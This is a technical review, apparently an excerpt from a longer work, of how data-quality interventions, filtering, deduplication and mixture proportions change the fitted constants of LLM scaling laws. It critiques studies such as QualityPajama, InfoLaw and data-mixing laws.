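*How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examines how all five constants of the Chinchilla law change with the data. The researchers built 23 datasets, called QualityPajama, from about 3 trillion tokens of English Common Crawl pages, and trained over 2,000 models on them. Fourteen came from simple filters, and the other nine included pages rewritten by a language model. For the filtered datasets, they trained models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters on up to 40 billion tokens, without repetition. They measured loss on held-out Common Crawl pages and on many kinds of text from the Pile.

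The table gives the constants for five of the datasets. The last two filters both started from the pages left after removing offensive and broken text. PageRank scores a page by the links that lead to it.

| Dataset | A | α | B | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pages | 1,012 | 0.26 | 1,537 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Offensive pages removed | 6,415 | 0.44 | 643 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Broken text also removed | 3,212 | 0.39 | 442 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
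| Then high PageRank only | 1,959 | 0.30 | 210 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Then exact duplicates removed | 2,472 | 0.34 | 157 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Here α and A are the parameters for model size, and β and B are those for training tokens, as in the Chinchilla law. The paper uses α inconsistently, for data in its background section and for model size in its fitting details and charts.

Every constant changed, and the changes often worked against each other. Removing offensive pages raised α, which makes the model-size penalty shrink faster, but also made A six times as large. It lowered B, which reduces the loss, but also lowered β, which increases it. Further filtering didn't keep moving the constants in the same direction. The fitted curves often crossed, so the best dataset depended on the scale and on whether compute, model size or text was the limiting resource.

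The exponents also determine how a developer should divide extra compute between a larger model and more tokens. Under the Chinchilla law, the best model size grows in proportion to C^a, where C is compute and a = β/(α + β). Ardalani and colleagues calculated a = 0.477 for the starting pages and 0.299 after removing offensive pages. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 3.0 times as large for the starting pages but only 2.0 times as large for the filtered ones. At the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1, its 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, the best model size varied by up to 14-fold between datasets and the best ratio of tokens to parameters by up to 182-fold.

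The results also depended on the test text. When Ardalani and colleagues ranked the filtered datasets by one of the constants, the rankings from different test texts had average correlations of only 0.32 to 0.46. Rankings of the datasets with rewritten pages were more consistent, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.91.

### How reliable are the fitted constants?

Many of the fitted values of E are implausibly low. The irreducible loss of real text can't be close to zero, but Ardalani and colleagues report in an appendix that E was below 0.1 for 59% of 299 pairings of a training set with a test text. The share was above 90% when the test text was code, foreign languages or academic papers, which are rare in the training pages. It was 82% for pairings with fewer than 30 training runs and 26% for those with more than 45.

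A wrong value for E, the irreducible loss, distorts the other constants because they shift to compensate for it. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports a compute exponent of 0.044 with the irreducible loss fixed at zero, and 0.065 with it fitted to the same runs. That difference of 0.021 is twice the error that moved the crossover from 29 billion to 12 trillion tokens.

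Ardalani and colleagues tried to correct the problem by adding a penalty that pulls E toward an estimate based on how often each token appears in the training and test texts. This reduced the share of near-zero values from 59% to 3.3%. The filters still changed the constants in consistent ways, which is good evidence that the fitting problem didn't cause all the differences. But the estimate includes a factor of 0.05, which they chose to match the usual range of losses, so the corrected E is partly an assumption.

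Each coefficient also tends to rise and fall with its exponent. Across the filtered datasets, A and α had a rank correlation of 0.88, and B and β had one of 0.96. Ardalani and colleagues see this as a real tradeoff, in which a filter that improves an exponent tends to worsen its coefficient. But some of the correlation must come from the fitting, because, as the example with X showed, an error in the exponent produces an error in the coefficient in the same direction even when the data haven't changed.

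The constants for the starting pages also give a suspiciously high loss of about 11.5 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens. The corrected Chinchilla constants give 2.5 for a model of this size, and guessing evenly among the 128,000 tokens in the study's vocabulary would give 11.8. Either the published constants use a different scale for loss, or they fit the measured range badly.

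Extrapolation makes all of this worse. The largest run on filtered data used at most 1.9 × 10^21 FLOPs, about 1/20,000 of the compute for Llama 3.1. Extrapolating that far widens the gap between the two most different token-to-parameter ratios by a factor of about 34 through the fitted exponents alone, so most of the 182-fold spread comes from extending the curves. The exact figure doesn't mean much, because calculating the spread from the constants in the table would put it in the thousands.

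The study claims that removing exact duplicates shrinks the dataset to 83% of its size but makes training 100 times as compute-efficient. The chart behind this claim extends to 10^35 FLOPs. The published constants give a saving of roughly 20-fold at the compute of Llama 3.1 and 100-fold only near 10^29 FLOPs. Even the 20-fold saving comes mostly from the constant E, which falls from 0.50 to 0.05 after deduplication. If E were the same for both datasets and the other constants were unchanged, the saving would be about twofold. The paper's own figures also don't quite agree. A looser form of deduplication reportedly needs 10 times less compute than exact deduplication and 300 times less than none, which would make the saving from exact deduplication 30-fold rather than 100-fold. Removing duplicates probably does save compute, but these fits can't show how much.

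### Can the exponent stay the same?

If two datasets have the same exponent and irreducible loss, their curves never cross. The better dataset is then worth a fixed multiple of the worse one at every scale, and quality would be easy to add to a scaling law. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, found something close to this in machine translation. They trained English-to-German models on up to 512 million pairs of sentences and fitted

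L(D) = a × (1/D + c)^p

D is the number of sentence pairs in millions, p is the exponent, and c reflects the limits of the model. The loss is close to a/D^p when there is little data, and it levels off at a × c^p as the amount of data grows without limit.

The researchers filtered a noisy web collection with two programs, CDS and Bicleaner. Separately, they damaged a clean collection by changing characters, deleting words or mismatching sentences in either the English input or the German output. In each experiment, a single exponent fitted all the datasets well. The last column of the table follows from the fitted constants.

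| Training data | a | p | Loss with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web collection, unfiltered | 2.50 | 0.278 | 0.98 |
| Web collection, CDS | 2.24 | 0.278 | 0.99 |
| Web collection, Bicleaner | 2.13 | 0.278 | 0.99 |
| Clean collection | 1.97 | 0.296 | 0.87 |
| Clean collection, noise in English | 2.22 | 0.296 | 1.00 |
| Clean collection, noise in German | 2.77 | 0.296 | 1.98 |

When data are scarce, a developer needs about 1.8 times as many unfiltered pairs to match the Bicleaner data ((2.50/2.13)^(1/0.278) ≈ 1.8). Bicleaner kept about 300 million of 750 million pairs, so the unfiltered collection was large enough to make up the difference. With enough data, all three web datasets led to nearly the same loss. But more data couldn't make up for added noise, especially in the German text that the models were learning to produce.

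The exponent did change when a model wrote the English half of each pair by translating German sentences. It was about 0.19 for these data and 0.28 for human translations. Bansal and colleagues suggest that random errors may average out as the dataset grows, while a translation program repeats the same mistakes.

These results seem to contradict those of Ardalani and colleagues, but the two studies fitted their curves differently. Bansal and colleagues assumed one exponent for each group of datasets and found that it fit the data well. Ardalani and colleagues let every constant vary, which can produce different exponents even when a shared one would fit almost as well. Refitting the QualityPajama runs with shared exponents would show how much of the disagreement comes from the fitting method. Translation is also a narrower task than predicting web text. Bansal and colleagues note that in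 earlier experiments with images, changing the inputs did change the exponent.

### Does better data call for a larger model?

According to *ScalingFilter* (2024), the AI company DeepSeek compared several datasets of known quality and found that better data increase the exponent a in C^a, which means more of any extra compute should go to a larger model. Ardalani and colleagues note that DeepSeek's researchers also suspected that differences in data partly explained why the 2020 and 2022 scaling laws disagree.

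The QualityPajama filters had the opposite effect. The starting pages had the highest *a* in the comparison, at 0.477, and the filtered datasets ranged from 0.299 to 0.336. In Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 experiments, *a* hardly depended on the dataset. Perhaps the QualityPajama filters didn't improve quality in DeepSeek's sense, or perhaps the fitted exponents are wrong. It is hard to tell which without a common measure of quality.

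### Redundant data and slowing gains

In *Sub-Scaling Laws*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a more specific explanation for differences between datasets. They trained over 400 models with 20 million to 7 billion parameters and found that loss sometimes falls more slowly than expected from earlier training. They call this sub-scaling and attribute it partly to redundant data, from which the model learns less with each new document.

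One way to measure redundancy is to group similar documents into clusters and calculate a density, which is high when many documents lie close together. The Pile had a density of 0.64. Deduplication lowered it to 0.56, and selecting documents for low density lowered it to 0.47. Models with 100 million and 800 million parameters improved more steadily on low-density data. Density is appealing because developers can compute it before training. It also describes a whole dataset, so it can reveal repetition that a score for single documents would miss.

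But density doesn't appear in the final formula for loss. Chen and colleagues multiply the Chinchilla data penalty by a correction,

R = 1 + 1/(1 + e^(−0.0081 × D/N))

and treat the model-size penalty similarly. R depends only on the number of tokens per parameter. It rises from 1.54 at 20 tokens per parameter to 2.00 at 1,000, whether the tokens come from a redundant dataset or a varied one. In a separate formula for benchmark performance, the correction does vary with density, but the researchers fit it to the results for each dataset, so they still have to train models to find it.

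The theoretical argument has a flaw as well. For redundant data, Chen and colleagues write the information gained from n samples as I₀ × n^(−α), which shrinks as n grows. Performance rises with this information, so under this equation a model would get worse with every added sample. They probably meant the information in each new sample rather than the total.

The formula predicts loss well when models train far beyond the Chinchilla ratio. With 500 billion training tokens, it cut the average prediction error from 2.5% to 0.16%. With 5 billion, it did slightly worse than the ordinary law. These results support a correction for very long training, but not a formula for data quality.

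### What theory predicts for the exponents

If developers had a theory for calculating the exponents from the text itself, they wouldn't need to fit them for each dataset. One older approach starts from the dimension of the data, and another starts from Zipf's law.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat examples as points in a space with d dimensions, where d is the number of independent ways examples can vary. A model with N parameters divides this space into about N regions and makes a simple approximation in each, so the width of a region is proportional to N^(−1/d). If the approximations are straight lines, the error grows with the square of the width and the loss with the square of the error. The loss above the irreducible level is therefore proportional to N^(−4/d), and the exponent α should be about 4/d, or larger if the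 data have a simple structure.

The theory worked well for artificial data whose dimension, d, the researchers controlled. For language, an exponent of 4/d would imply a dimension of about 53, given the measured exponent of 0.076. But Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90, which would give an exponent of 0.044 or less. The result fits the theory only because 4/d is a lower limit on the exponent. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) adds that the exponents depend on the data only when either model size or the amount of data is the bottleneck. Otherwise, the theory predicts an exponent of 1 for any dataset.

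The theory doesn't clearly predict how data quality affects the exponent. Removing garbled text should reduce the number of dimensions and raise the exponent, while removing duplicates might do the reverse. But in the QualityPajama fits, α fell from 0.44 to 0.39 after broken text was removed.

Under Zipf's law, the most common word in a language is about twice as frequent as the second and three times as frequent as the third. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) shows that if the frequency of the k-th item falls as k^(−(1+s)), a simple learner's error falls as n^(−s/(1+s)), where n is the amount of data.

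In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to skills and pieces of knowledge, which they assume a model learns from most to least frequent. A model that has learned the first n skills still fails on the rarer ones, whose total frequency is proportional to n^(−s). If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N, and α equals s. If the model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, n grows as D^(1/(1+s)), and β equals s/(1+s). So the theory predicts β = α/(1+α).

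We can test this prediction with the exponents that Ardalani and colleagues list for twelve datasets. These exponents come from a different set of fits, in which the starting pages have an α of 0.35 instead of 0.26. Five of the twelve are below.

| Dataset | Zipf exponent | α | Predicted β | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pages | 1.18 | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.254 |
| Offensive pages removed | 1.10 | 0.434 | 0.303 | 0.198 |
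| Exact duplicates removed | 1.16 | 0.350 | 0.259 | 0.209 |
| Near-duplicates removed | 1.39 | 0.339 | 0.253 | 0.239 |
| Low PageRank only | 1.39 | 0.377 | 0.274 | 0.181 |

The prediction is almost exact for the starting pages but too high for all twelve datasets. The theory also implies that α and β should rise together, but in these fits their correlation is about −0.5.

Token frequencies don't explain the differences either. The Zipf exponent had a correlation of −0.37 with α and almost none with β. The last two datasets in the table have nearly the same Zipf exponent but very different values of β. This is weaker evidence against Michaud and colleagues, because skill frequencies may not follow token frequencies.

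Scaling laws may not require power laws in the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trained small models on random walks, in which each step moves to a random neighbor in a network of 8,000 points. Neither the network nor the walks contained a power law, but the loss still followed one. Other researchers continue to develop the connection between scaling laws and word frequencies, as in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025).

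The most successful prediction of the data exponent so far comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They argue that more training data (D) mainly helps a model use words from further back in the text. The connection between two tokens a distance n apart weakens as n^(−r), and a model can learn from it only if it is stronger than the random noise in the training data, which is proportional to 1/√D. The useful distance therefore grows as D^(1/(2r)). Uncertainty about the next token falls with context length as n^(−g). Combining these two relationships gives a data exponent of g/(2r).

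Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories, g was 0.325 and r was 0.88, giving a predicted exponent of 0.185. The predicted exponent for Wikipedia was 0.141. Both predictions closely matched the results of real training, without fitting any constants to the losses. The useful distance was only a few tens of tokens in these experiments, and the researchers leave open whether the theory holds for models trained on trillions of tokens.

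A developer still couldn't use the theory to choose between datasets. Counting pairs of tokens is enough to find r, but finding g requires training models on the data. The theory also predicts only the exponent, and the crossover depends on the coefficients too. The tests used the same kind of text for training and testing, but comparing datasets requires a common test text. The predicted exponents have margins of error of 0.013 for TinyStories and 0.025 for Wikipedia, both larger than the 0.01 change that moved the crossover between X and Y from 29 billion tokens to 12 trillion.

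## Can quality be written into the formula?

No theory yet predicts a dataset's exponents accurately enough for developers to choose between datasets. Researchers have published several formulas that take a more direct approach. These formulas keep one set of constants for all datasets and add a term for quality, whose value the developer supplies before training.

### Effective tokens

The simplest change is to replace the number of training tokens, D, with an effective number, q × D, where q is a quality factor. The data penalty becomes B/(q × D)^β. If one dataset has twice the quality factor of another, a developer needs half as many tokens of it to reach the same loss, however large the run. Bansal and colleagues' filtered translation data roughly fit this pattern, but the QualityPajama datasets did not, because their curves often crossed.

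Chang and colleagues calculate the quality factor from two properties of the text:

D_q = D × exp(c₁ × diversity + c₂ × syntheticity)

Diversity is the size of the text after it is compressed with gzip, a common program, divided by its original size. Repetitive text compresses well, so it scores low. Syntheticity is 1 divided by the perplexity of the text under Llama-2 7B chat, an older Meta model. Predictable text scores high, as model-written text usually does. A developer can calculate both before training.

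The researchers used three kinds of text: random web documents, documents selected for their resemblance to the test questions, and text that a larger Llama model wrote from web documents. They trained models with 25 million to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted the formula to 210 data points. It predicts average accuracy on eight benchmarks of commonsense reasoning, not loss:

accuracy = E + A/N^α + B/D_q^β

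A and B are negative here, so accuracy rises with model size and effective tokens. The other important constants are c₁ = −12.8 and c₂ = 0.64. The table applies the published constants to a model with 500 million parameters and 2 billion tokens of text. N is in millions because the constants match the measured accuracies only in that unit.

| | Random text | Selected and rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
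| Diversity | 0.364 | 0.286 |
| Syntheticity | 0.026 | 0.119 |
| Quality factor | 0.0098 | 0.0280 |
| Predicted accuracy | 45.6% | 46.8% |

Only the ratio of the quality factors matters, and by that ratio one rewritten token is worth about 2.9 random ones. Lower diversity alone would give a ratio of 2.7, so it accounts for nearly all of the effect.

The sign of c₁ probably reflects the choice of datasets, since it would be strange if less diverse text were better in general. The rewritten text was the least diverse, but it was also the most like the tests, because the prompt asked the Llama model to turn each document into a commonsense reasoning problem with an answer. With only three kinds of text, the fit can't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of similarity to the tests.

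The diversity score is also unstable. Chang and colleagues report 0.463 for a random sample of 90% of the random text and 0.364 for all of it. According to the formula, a token in the full set is worth 3.6 times as much as one in the sample, although both sets contain essentially the same documents.

The study reports a correlation of 0.83 between predicted and actual accuracy, but the researchers calculated it on the same runs they used to fit the formula, and the study includes no test on a new dataset. The researchers tried four versions of the quality factor, and the best explained 45% of the variation in accuracy. The two figures seem inconsistent, since a correlation of 0.83 would normally mean that the formula explained about 69%.

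D in this formula counts distinct tokens, but the models went through their training text about 10 to 48 times. The fitted constants therefore mix the value of new text with the harm from repeating it. The largest model had a loss of 0.25 on the smallest random sample and 11.33 on other text, so it had largely memorized the sample.

### Does artificial noise stand in for bad text?

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, avoid some of these problems by controlling quality themselves. They add a quality parameter Q to the Chinchilla law:

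L = A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ) + E

Q is 1 for clean data and lower for damaged data, and the fitted exponent γ sets how much the damage matters. In the experiments, Q is the share of documents left undamaged.

For language modeling, the researchers took English web text from C4 and damaged up to half of the documents by replacing half of the tokens in each with random ones. They used seven values of Q from 1.0 to 0.5 and three dataset sizes, and trained three models for each combination, or 63 runs in all. Another 63 runs tested English-to-German translation, with half the tokens in each damaged sentence pair replaced by blanks. They used only one model size for each task, so they could not fit A and α or test the model-size term.

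For language modeling, the main fit gave B = 1,442, β = 0.396, γ = 0.401 and E = 3.44. The table compares the effect of damaging half the documents with the effect these constants predict.

| Training tokens | Loss, no damage | Loss, half damaged | Measured increase | Predicted increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.40 | 4.70 | 0.298 | 0.310 |
| 1 billion | 3.82 | 3.95 | 0.129 | 0.125 |
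| 10 billion | 3.58 | 3.67 | 0.087 | 0.050 |

The formula works well for the two smaller datasets but underestimates the harm from noise by about 40% in the largest one, which suggests it may extrapolate poorly. Under the formula, this harm disappears as the dataset grows, but the measured harm shrinks more slowly. In the translation experiments of Bansal and colleagues, some kinds of noise raised the loss even with unlimited data. Noise may therefore raise the irreducible loss, E, which the formula keeps the same for every value of Q.

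The effective number of tokens is D × Q^(γ/β), and for language modeling γ/β is 1.01. A dataset with half of its documents damaged is therefore worth about as much as a clean dataset half its size, so the damaged documents add almost nothing. In translation, γ/β is 0.69, and when half of the sentence pairs are damaged, each damaged pair is worth about a quarter of a clean one. Subramanyam and colleagues conclude from the low value of γ that models tolerate noise well and that the effective dataset shrinks more slowly than quality, but γ describes how quality affects the loss, while the effective dataset size depends on γ/β.

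The study also includes a fit on "unseen data". The researchers measured the models' loss on different text and fitted the constants again, so this fit doesn't test prediction. E rose from 3.44 to 4.54, and γ fell from 0.40 to 0.34. The form of the equation still worked, but its constants depended on the test text.

To check that random tokens are a fair substitute for real flaws, the researchers used another model to compare the meaning of clean and damaged documents. Similarity fell steadily as they added noise, confirming that the noise destroys meaning. But bad web pages are often bad in other ways. For example, a model can learn very little from an advertisement even when it is fluent. Nait Saada and colleagues found that web text with shuffled tokens behaved quite differently from web text sorted by classifier score, which is direct evidence that results on artificial noise may not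 carry over to real low-quality text.

For real data, Subramanyam and colleagues suggest starting with a trusted collection and giving it a Q of about 1. The developer then chooses measurable flaws, combines them into a weighted deficiency Δ, and calculates Q = exp(−Δ). The weights come from judgment or preliminary experiments. They don't test this method on real datasets in the study, so we don't know whether the resulting Q would predict anything.

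Another problem is that the definition of Δ requires the deficiencies of two independent datasets to sum when a developer combines them. Two halves of a crawl that each have a Q of 0.9 would then have a Q of 0.81 together, although the text has not changed.

### Adding up information from score bands

*InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance study, uses real web text and much larger models. It also accounts for repetition, because a developer who wants more high-scoring text than the pool contains has to repeat it. Its formula, also called InfoLaw, assigns each training run an amount of "information" and uses that amount to predict the result. The calculation has five steps.

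1. Score every document with the classifiers from FineWeb-Edu and *DataComp-LM*, average the two scores, and sort the pool into six buckets: the top 5%, the next 15%, and four buckets of 20% each.
2. For each bucket, work out M, the number of distinct tokens that the model will read, and R, the average number of times it will read them.
3. Give each bucket a density f = e^(−0.922 × d), where d is 0 for the best bucket and 5 for the worst. Each bucket's text is thus worth about 40% as much as text from the bucket above.
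4. Calculate the information from each bucket as f × M × log D × (1 − e^(−λR/log D)) and add up the results to get I. The part in parentheses rises toward 1 with repetition, so each pass adds less than the one before.
5. Predict the loss as L = 3.74 × I^(−0.0441).

The rate λ grows with model size according to λ = 0.140 × ln F + 0.018, where F is the number of operations the model performs per token. Larger models therefore learn more from the first pass and gain less from later ones.

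The next table shows the calculation for two of the study's recipes, with 100 billion training tokens from a pool of the same size. The calculation uses an illustrative value of 0.2 for λ/log D and leaves out the common factor log D. The published shares add up to 98%.

| Bucket | Density | High-quality recipe | Information | Medium-quality recipe | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 1 | 80 billion tokens, 16 passes | 4.80 | 48 billion tokens, 9.6 passes | 4.27 |
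| Next 15% | 0.40 | 10 billion tokens | 0.72 | 23 billion tokens, 1.5 passes | 1.58 |
| Next 60% | 0.16 to 0.025 | 8 billion tokens | 0.13 | 27 billion tokens | 0.48 |
| Total | | 98 billion tokens | 5.65 | 98 billion tokens | 6.33 |

The medium-quality recipe supplies 12% more information, because most of the other recipe's tokens are text the model has already read many times. The order was the same in two real runs with 850-million-parameter models, where the model that read the top bucket about 16 times finished with a higher loss than the one that read it about 10 times.

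Liu and colleagues fitted the formula to 27 runs, using three recipes and nine models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They then tested it on new recipes and on models with up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion training tokens. The average error in the predicted loss was 0.15% and the largest was 0.96%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the small models predicted lower losses for the large models than they reached.

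Because the exponent is so low, a small error in the loss corresponds to a much larger error in information. In the worked example, 12% more information lowers the loss by only 0.5%. The typical error of 0.15% in the loss corresponds to about 3.5% of the information, which is small enough to tell the two recipes apart. The largest error, 0.96%, corresponds to about 24%, which is too large to distinguish them.

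A harder test used 25 random recipes for the 1.2-billion-parameter model. With model size fixed, the formula had to predict differences between the recipes alone. Predicted and measured losses had a correlation of 0.76, so the predictions accounted for about 58% of the variation. Predictions this accurate would help a developer discard bad recipes but could easily miss the best one. Liu and colleagues also used the formula to search for the best recipe for a 2.5-billion-parameter model. The recipe they found took half of the tokens from the top bucket and nearly all the rest from the second, and the model trained on it did better than those trained on the standard recipes.

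### What the researchers chose after seeing results

The researchers estimated many parameters from 27 runs. In the first stage, they fitted the rate at which density falls and a separate λ for each of the nine model sizes. They sampled 100,000 combinations and kept the one whose information values best matched the ranking of the losses. They then fitted one curve through the nine values of λ and another that converts information into loss.

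They also chose the form of the equation by comparing results. Without log D in the exponent, the formula overestimated the performance of large models with long training runs. Dividing by a power of D gave no usable relationship between information and loss. The researchers kept log D because it worked across the full range of models, from 252 million to 7 billion parameters. They preferred a logarithmic curve for λ to two alternatives partly because it extrapolated better to larger models. They therefore used the large runs to help choose the formula, though not to fit its constants, so the reported error of 0.15% is probably somewhat lower than a developer would get on entirely new runs.

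The ratio of tokens to parameters causes another problem. All 27 runs overtrained their models to the same degree, using more tokens than would be best for the compute budget. When Liu and colleagues increased the degree of overtraining from 3.6 to 25, the results fell on a new curve, roughly parallel to the first. The study does not explain the shift, so a developer who changes this ratio would apparently need new runs to find the new curve.

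One result suggests the densities aren't just a product of flexible fitting. When the researchers repeated the work on RefinedWeb, a different filtered version of Common Crawl, the density fell at a rate of 0.93 per bucket, almost the same as the original 0.92. The average error on a recipe left out of the fit was 0.24%. But they had to re-estimate λ for each of the three model sizes, and both pools come from the same crawl.

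But the buckets only rank data within a pool, so the top 5% of a poor pool gets the same density, 1, as the top 5% of an excellent one. If the same recipe takes the same number of tokens from each pool, InfoLaw assigns both training sets the same amount of information. A developer can use it to help choose a recipe for one pool, but not to find out which pool is better.

### Proportions instead of quality

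Data-mixture laws predict the loss on a chosen test text from the proportion of training text that comes from each named source, such as Wikipedia, books or code. They use no quality scale, so a source can be good for one purpose and bad for another.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, use the following formula for a fixed model size and number of tokens:

L = c + k × exp(t₁r₁ + t₂r₂ + …)

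Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the proportions of the sources, and the other letters are fitted constants. A source with a negative t lowers the loss on the test text. If the loss on books is 2.5 + exp(−2 × books + 0.2 × code), a training set with 25% books and 75% code gives a loss of 3.20, and one with 75% books and 25% code gives 2.73. The loss on code has its own constants, and code would probably have a negative t there.

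The researchers trained models on 32 mixtures of code, books and web pages. They fitted the formula to 24 of these and used it to predict the losses for the other eight. The average error was 0.037 for code, 0.007 for books and 0.008 for web pages. Guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest losses would have given errors of 0.88, 0.13 and 0.10.

Proportions lie between 0 and 1, so predicting a new mixture's loss mostly means filling gaps between mixtures researchers have already tried. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that many formulas would work well for this, and they chose theirs partly because it has few constants. Good predictions therefore don't show that the formula describes how sources interact. They used ordinary scaling laws to extrapolate each mixture's loss to more training and bigger models, then fitted the mixture law to the extrapolated losses. A model with 1 billion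 parameters trained on the mixture they chose this way matched one trained on the default mixture for 48% more steps.

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put model size, training tokens and proportions into one equation:

L = E + 1/(C₁h₁^γ₁ + C₂h₂^γ₂ + …) + A/N^α + B/D^β

Each h is a source's proportion of the mixture, and each source has its own constants C and γ. In this additive law, the mixture changes only the loss that remains at unlimited scale, so the best mixture is the same at every scale. A second version, the joint law, also makes A and B depend on the mixture, so the best mixture can change with scale. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) notes that the joint law needs more runs for a stable fit.

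The researchers fitted both laws to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on the seven sources in SlimPajama. They then predicted the losses of models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on new mixtures. The average error was 1.39% for the additive law and 1.30% for the joint law. With the additive law, the error ranged from about 0.3% on C4 to 4.45% on Wikipedia. Letting the exponents also depend on the mixture lowered the average error only to 1.21%. This is some evidence that changing the data need not change the exponents as much as the QualityPajama fits suggest, although the two studies varied the data in different ways.

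Shukor and colleagues also tested whether a predicted mixture produces a better model. They chose one mixture to minimize the loss on OpenHermes, a small collection of high-quality instructions and answers, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens from that mixture. The model scored 37% on MMLU. Equal proportions gave 30%, and SlimPajama's standard proportions gave 25%, which is no better than guessing. Scores on several other benchmarks hardly changed, and the standard mixture did slightly better on ARC Challenge.

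Independent comparisons show that the formulas differ in accuracy. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) tested them on 64 models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture of 17 sources from the Pile. The average error on mixtures left out of the fit was 2.2% for the additive law, 7.0% for the exponential law of Ye and colleagues, and 3.0% for *BiMix* (2024), which predicts the loss on each source from that source's own proportion. In absolute terms, the exponential law's average error was nearly as low as the additive law's (0.059 and 0.052), so its high percentage error probably comes from sources with very low losses.

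Dai and Zheng call the existing laws "black boxes" and derive their own from a theory. They extend the idea of Michaud and colleagues that a model learns skills from most to least frequent. In their theory, all sources share the most basic skills, but each also has rare skills of its own, which compete for space in the model. Raising the share of code makes code skills more valuable in training, so the model has less room for the rare skills of other sources. A second term in their law depends on how often the model has seen each source and favors sources that are harder to learn.

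This law had the lowest error, 1.5%, with 85 constants instead of the additive law's 595. It also extrapolated well. The researchers fitted it only to 122-million-parameter models and used it to choose a mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model. That model reached the same loss as one trained on the additive law's mixture, which Shukor and colleagues had derived from runs at many sizes, including the target size. The theory does not yet cover test text from outside the training sources, or benchmark scores.

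### How the formulas compare

The table applies the four tests for a law of quality to each formula.

| Formula | Measured before training | Carries over to other datasets | Holds at larger scale | Reflects abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective tokens (Chang and colleagues) | Yes, from compression and perplexity | Untested, and unstable within one pool | Untested | Partly: eight similar benchmarks |
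| Quality parameter Q (Subramanyam and colleagues) | Only for artificial noise | Untested on real differences in quality | Untested: one model size per task | No: loss only |
| InfoLaw (Liu and colleagues) | Yes, from classifier scores | Only the densities, between two similar pools | Yes, up to 7 billion parameters | Partly: five benchmarks |
| Exponential mixture law (Ye and colleagues) | Proportions yes, their effects no | No: constants belong to named sources | Partly, with the help of other scaling laws | No: loss only |
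| Additive and joint mixture laws (Shukor and colleagues) | Proportions yes, their effects no | No: constants belong to named sources | Yes, up to 7 billion parameters | Indirectly: one chosen mixture raised some scores |

InfoLaw's partial success on the last test comes from its unusual definition of loss. Liu and colleagues calculate it from five benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC, using perplexity rather than accuracy because perplexity changes more smoothly.

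No formula clearly passes the second test. InfoLaw and the laws of Shukor and colleagues predict the performance of large models best, but they also rely most on constants fitted to one collection of text. For the two formulas that define quality more generally, the evidence that it predicts anything outside the experiments used to fit them is weakest.

### Is a local law enough?

Defenders of these formulas can reply that developers don't need a universal measure of quality. A developer has to choose a recipe for one pool, one budget and a set of goals, so a law that works only for that pool is enough. The Chinchilla law is local too, and developers still find it useful after fitting it to their own data.

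The evidence for this view is good. Shukor and colleagues found that about 10 mixtures were enough to fit their laws for four sources, and about 20 for six or eight. *Aioli* (2024) fitted the exponential law in six settings and found that it explained 99.1% of the variation in loss on average. The predictions don't have to be perfect, because small changes in the proportions near the best recipe have little effect on the loss. In experiments with models trained on both text and images, Shukor and colleagues got similar results from the additive and joint laws, although only the joint law adjusted the mixture to the size of the model.

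The main objection is that every new pool or score needs a new fit. If a developer adds a source, the existing runs contain no information about its constants. Changing the filter on an old source has the same effect, because "web pages" now refers to different text. A new classifier would put different documents in InfoLaw's buckets. In each case, the developer has to train models on the new data before the formula can predict its value, but developers often need that prediction to decide whether to collect or buy the data.

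*Chameleon* (2025) trained a 684-million-parameter model on SlimPajama using the mixture that Ye and colleagues had optimized for the Pile, without a new fit. This mixture gave worse perplexity on books (45.1 against 39.2) and on both kinds of web text than a mixture chosen for SlimPajama by another method, but slightly better perplexity on scientific papers and code. The two methods differ in other ways, so the poor transfer may not explain the whole difference.

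A new fit can also take a lot of compute. According to *Chameleon*, the method of Ye and colleagues uses four model sizes and 20 mixtures. In their main text experiment, Shukor and colleagues used about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOPs for fitting, four times as much as for one of their 7-billion-parameter runs. They could have managed with fewer mixtures, and the compute would be small next to that used to train a leading model. But a smaller developer may need less compute to train on two candidate mixtures and compare the results.

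The comparison with the Chinchilla law is only partly fair, because D still counts tokens after a new fit, so a developer can compare it across datasets. But a 20% share of "books" or a place in the top 5% means little unless the developer knows which books or which pool. The mixture laws also treat each source as uniform, so a developer can use them to decide whether to add more code, but not which code to keep.

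Finally, Shukor and colleagues assume that every source has an unlimited supply of fresh text. This assumption is least realistic for the small, carefully edited sources that developers most want to use. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) addresses mixtures in which such sources run out.

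## Is it better to repeat good data or to add worse data?

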